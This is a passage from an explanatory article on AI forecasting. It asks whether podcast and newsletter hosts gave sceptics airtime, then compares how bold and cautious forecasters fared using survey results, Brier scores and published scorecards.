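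| 2025 | Douglas and Bricken, Dwarkesh Podcast | AI agents can do someone's taxes by the end of 2026 | None | Open until 31 December |
| June 2025 | Patel, newsletter | AI does business taxes by 2028 and learns on the job by 2032 | 50% each | Open |
| October 2025 | Karpathy, Dwarkesh Podcast | AGI in about ten years | None | Open |
| January 2026 | METR forecaster, *Planned Obsolescence* | AI's software skills in 2026 | Not compared here | Too slow within weeks |
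| May 2026 | Clark, *Import AI* | AI can build its successor unaided by the end of 2028 | 60% or more | Open |
| November 2026 | Patel, newsletter | Superintelligence by 2030 | None | Open |

Most of these forecasts can't have a Brier score yet, and those without a probability never will. Karpathy, for instance, could mean that AGI is almost certain within 12 years or that it has an even chance of taking more than ten. The open forecasts don't all conflict, since Clark could be right about AI research in 2028 and Barnett about economic growth in 2038.

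### Did sceptics get airtime?

Doubts about rapid AI progress clearly got some airtime on Patel's podcast. He interviewed Karpathy for nearly two and a half hours, and the page for that episode, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, advertises Karpathy's view that AGI will blend into the usual 2% economic growth. A month later Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Patel's September 2026 panel opened with almost 19 minutes on reasons why AI might not rapidly improve itself. According to Patel's transcript, John Schulman pointed out in that part that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

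These episodes also drew attention. In *Fortune*, Roytburg (2025) wrote that Karpathy's interview "sent shockwaves through the tech world". Patel's sceptical essay of June 2025 had 1,454 likes on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, compared with 919 for his "Notes on China" and 339 for the Karpathy episode.

Newsletters also publish sceptics. In September 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith ran a guest post by the futurist Ramez Naam, after the two had argued at length in private. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) made the case against recursive self-improvement. Sayash Kapoor co-writes *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter whose central claim is that AI will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he wasn't surprised by AI's weak results on METR's open-ended tasks. METR's findings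 support him on that point.

Some sceptics are at least as confident as Kokotajlo. Ed Zitron, who hosts the podcast *Better Offline*, has long argued that the AI boom is a bubble. A medium that favours confident guests would favour him too, so it wouldn't necessarily favour forecasters who predict early dates.

A dozen well-known cases show that hosts don't shut sceptics out, but not how often sceptics appear. Many of the "sceptics" on AI podcasts would seem like enthusiasts elsewhere. Karpathy, for example, expects AGI within about a decade, and Erdil now expects full automation by about 2040. The missing forecasters may be those who expect neither AGI nor full automation in their lifetimes.

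### Did bold forecasters do worse?

A proper test requires many people to forecast the same things at the same time. The closest thing to one for AI is a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through X or the site's newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

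Their median forecasts for tests of AI ability were quite good. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too pessimistic about Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual). Their largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion.

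People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than people who gave later dates, but the difference could easily be chance. This is the most direct evidence available on whether people who expect early dates are worse forecasters, and it suggests that they aren't, at least over one year. It doesn't settle who is right about 2030 because, as Epoch AI points out about Lifland and Erdil, two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean.

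The survey also asked four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI dropped its rating for persuasion during the year, which left three questions to score. The median forecasts of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting by themselves. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. The forecasters' caution hurt their score, since someone who had said 90% each time would have scored 0.01. But three related questions are far too few to judge anybody by.

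Todd's comparison covers more kinds of forecasters over 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He has publicly argued for early dates, so his choice of questions is worth checking, but he counted his own forecasts among those that underestimated progress.

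The superforecasters' result makes it harder to apply Tetlock's findings directly to AI. Superforecasters, whom Tetlock's later research made famous, tend to think like foxes. They usually do well by expecting little to change, but this habit may have made their forecasts less accurate in a field that was changing quickly. If hosts had replaced their usual guests with superforecasters in early 2025, listeners would probably have been less prepared for 2026.

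Bold forecasters do badly on another scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By 15 August it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and marked four of them as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. But the scorecard, which is anonymous, was meant to log the "loudest" predictions from any source, not just podcasts. Loud predictions that failed are easier to find than quiet ones that underestimated AI, which few people remember.

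Its verdicts are also debatable. It marked Sam Altman's forecast that agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as a miss, while the AI Futures Project judged its own, rather similar prediction for that year to be fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible because neither forecaster specified how many agents would have to be doing what work for the prediction to come true.

Listeners would learn less than they might expect from even a clear result in the next few years. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 60%, Erdil puts it at 20%, and a listener starts out trusting them equally. If it happens, the listener should be about 75% confident that Kokotajlo understood AI better, and if it doesn't, about 67% confident that Erdil did.
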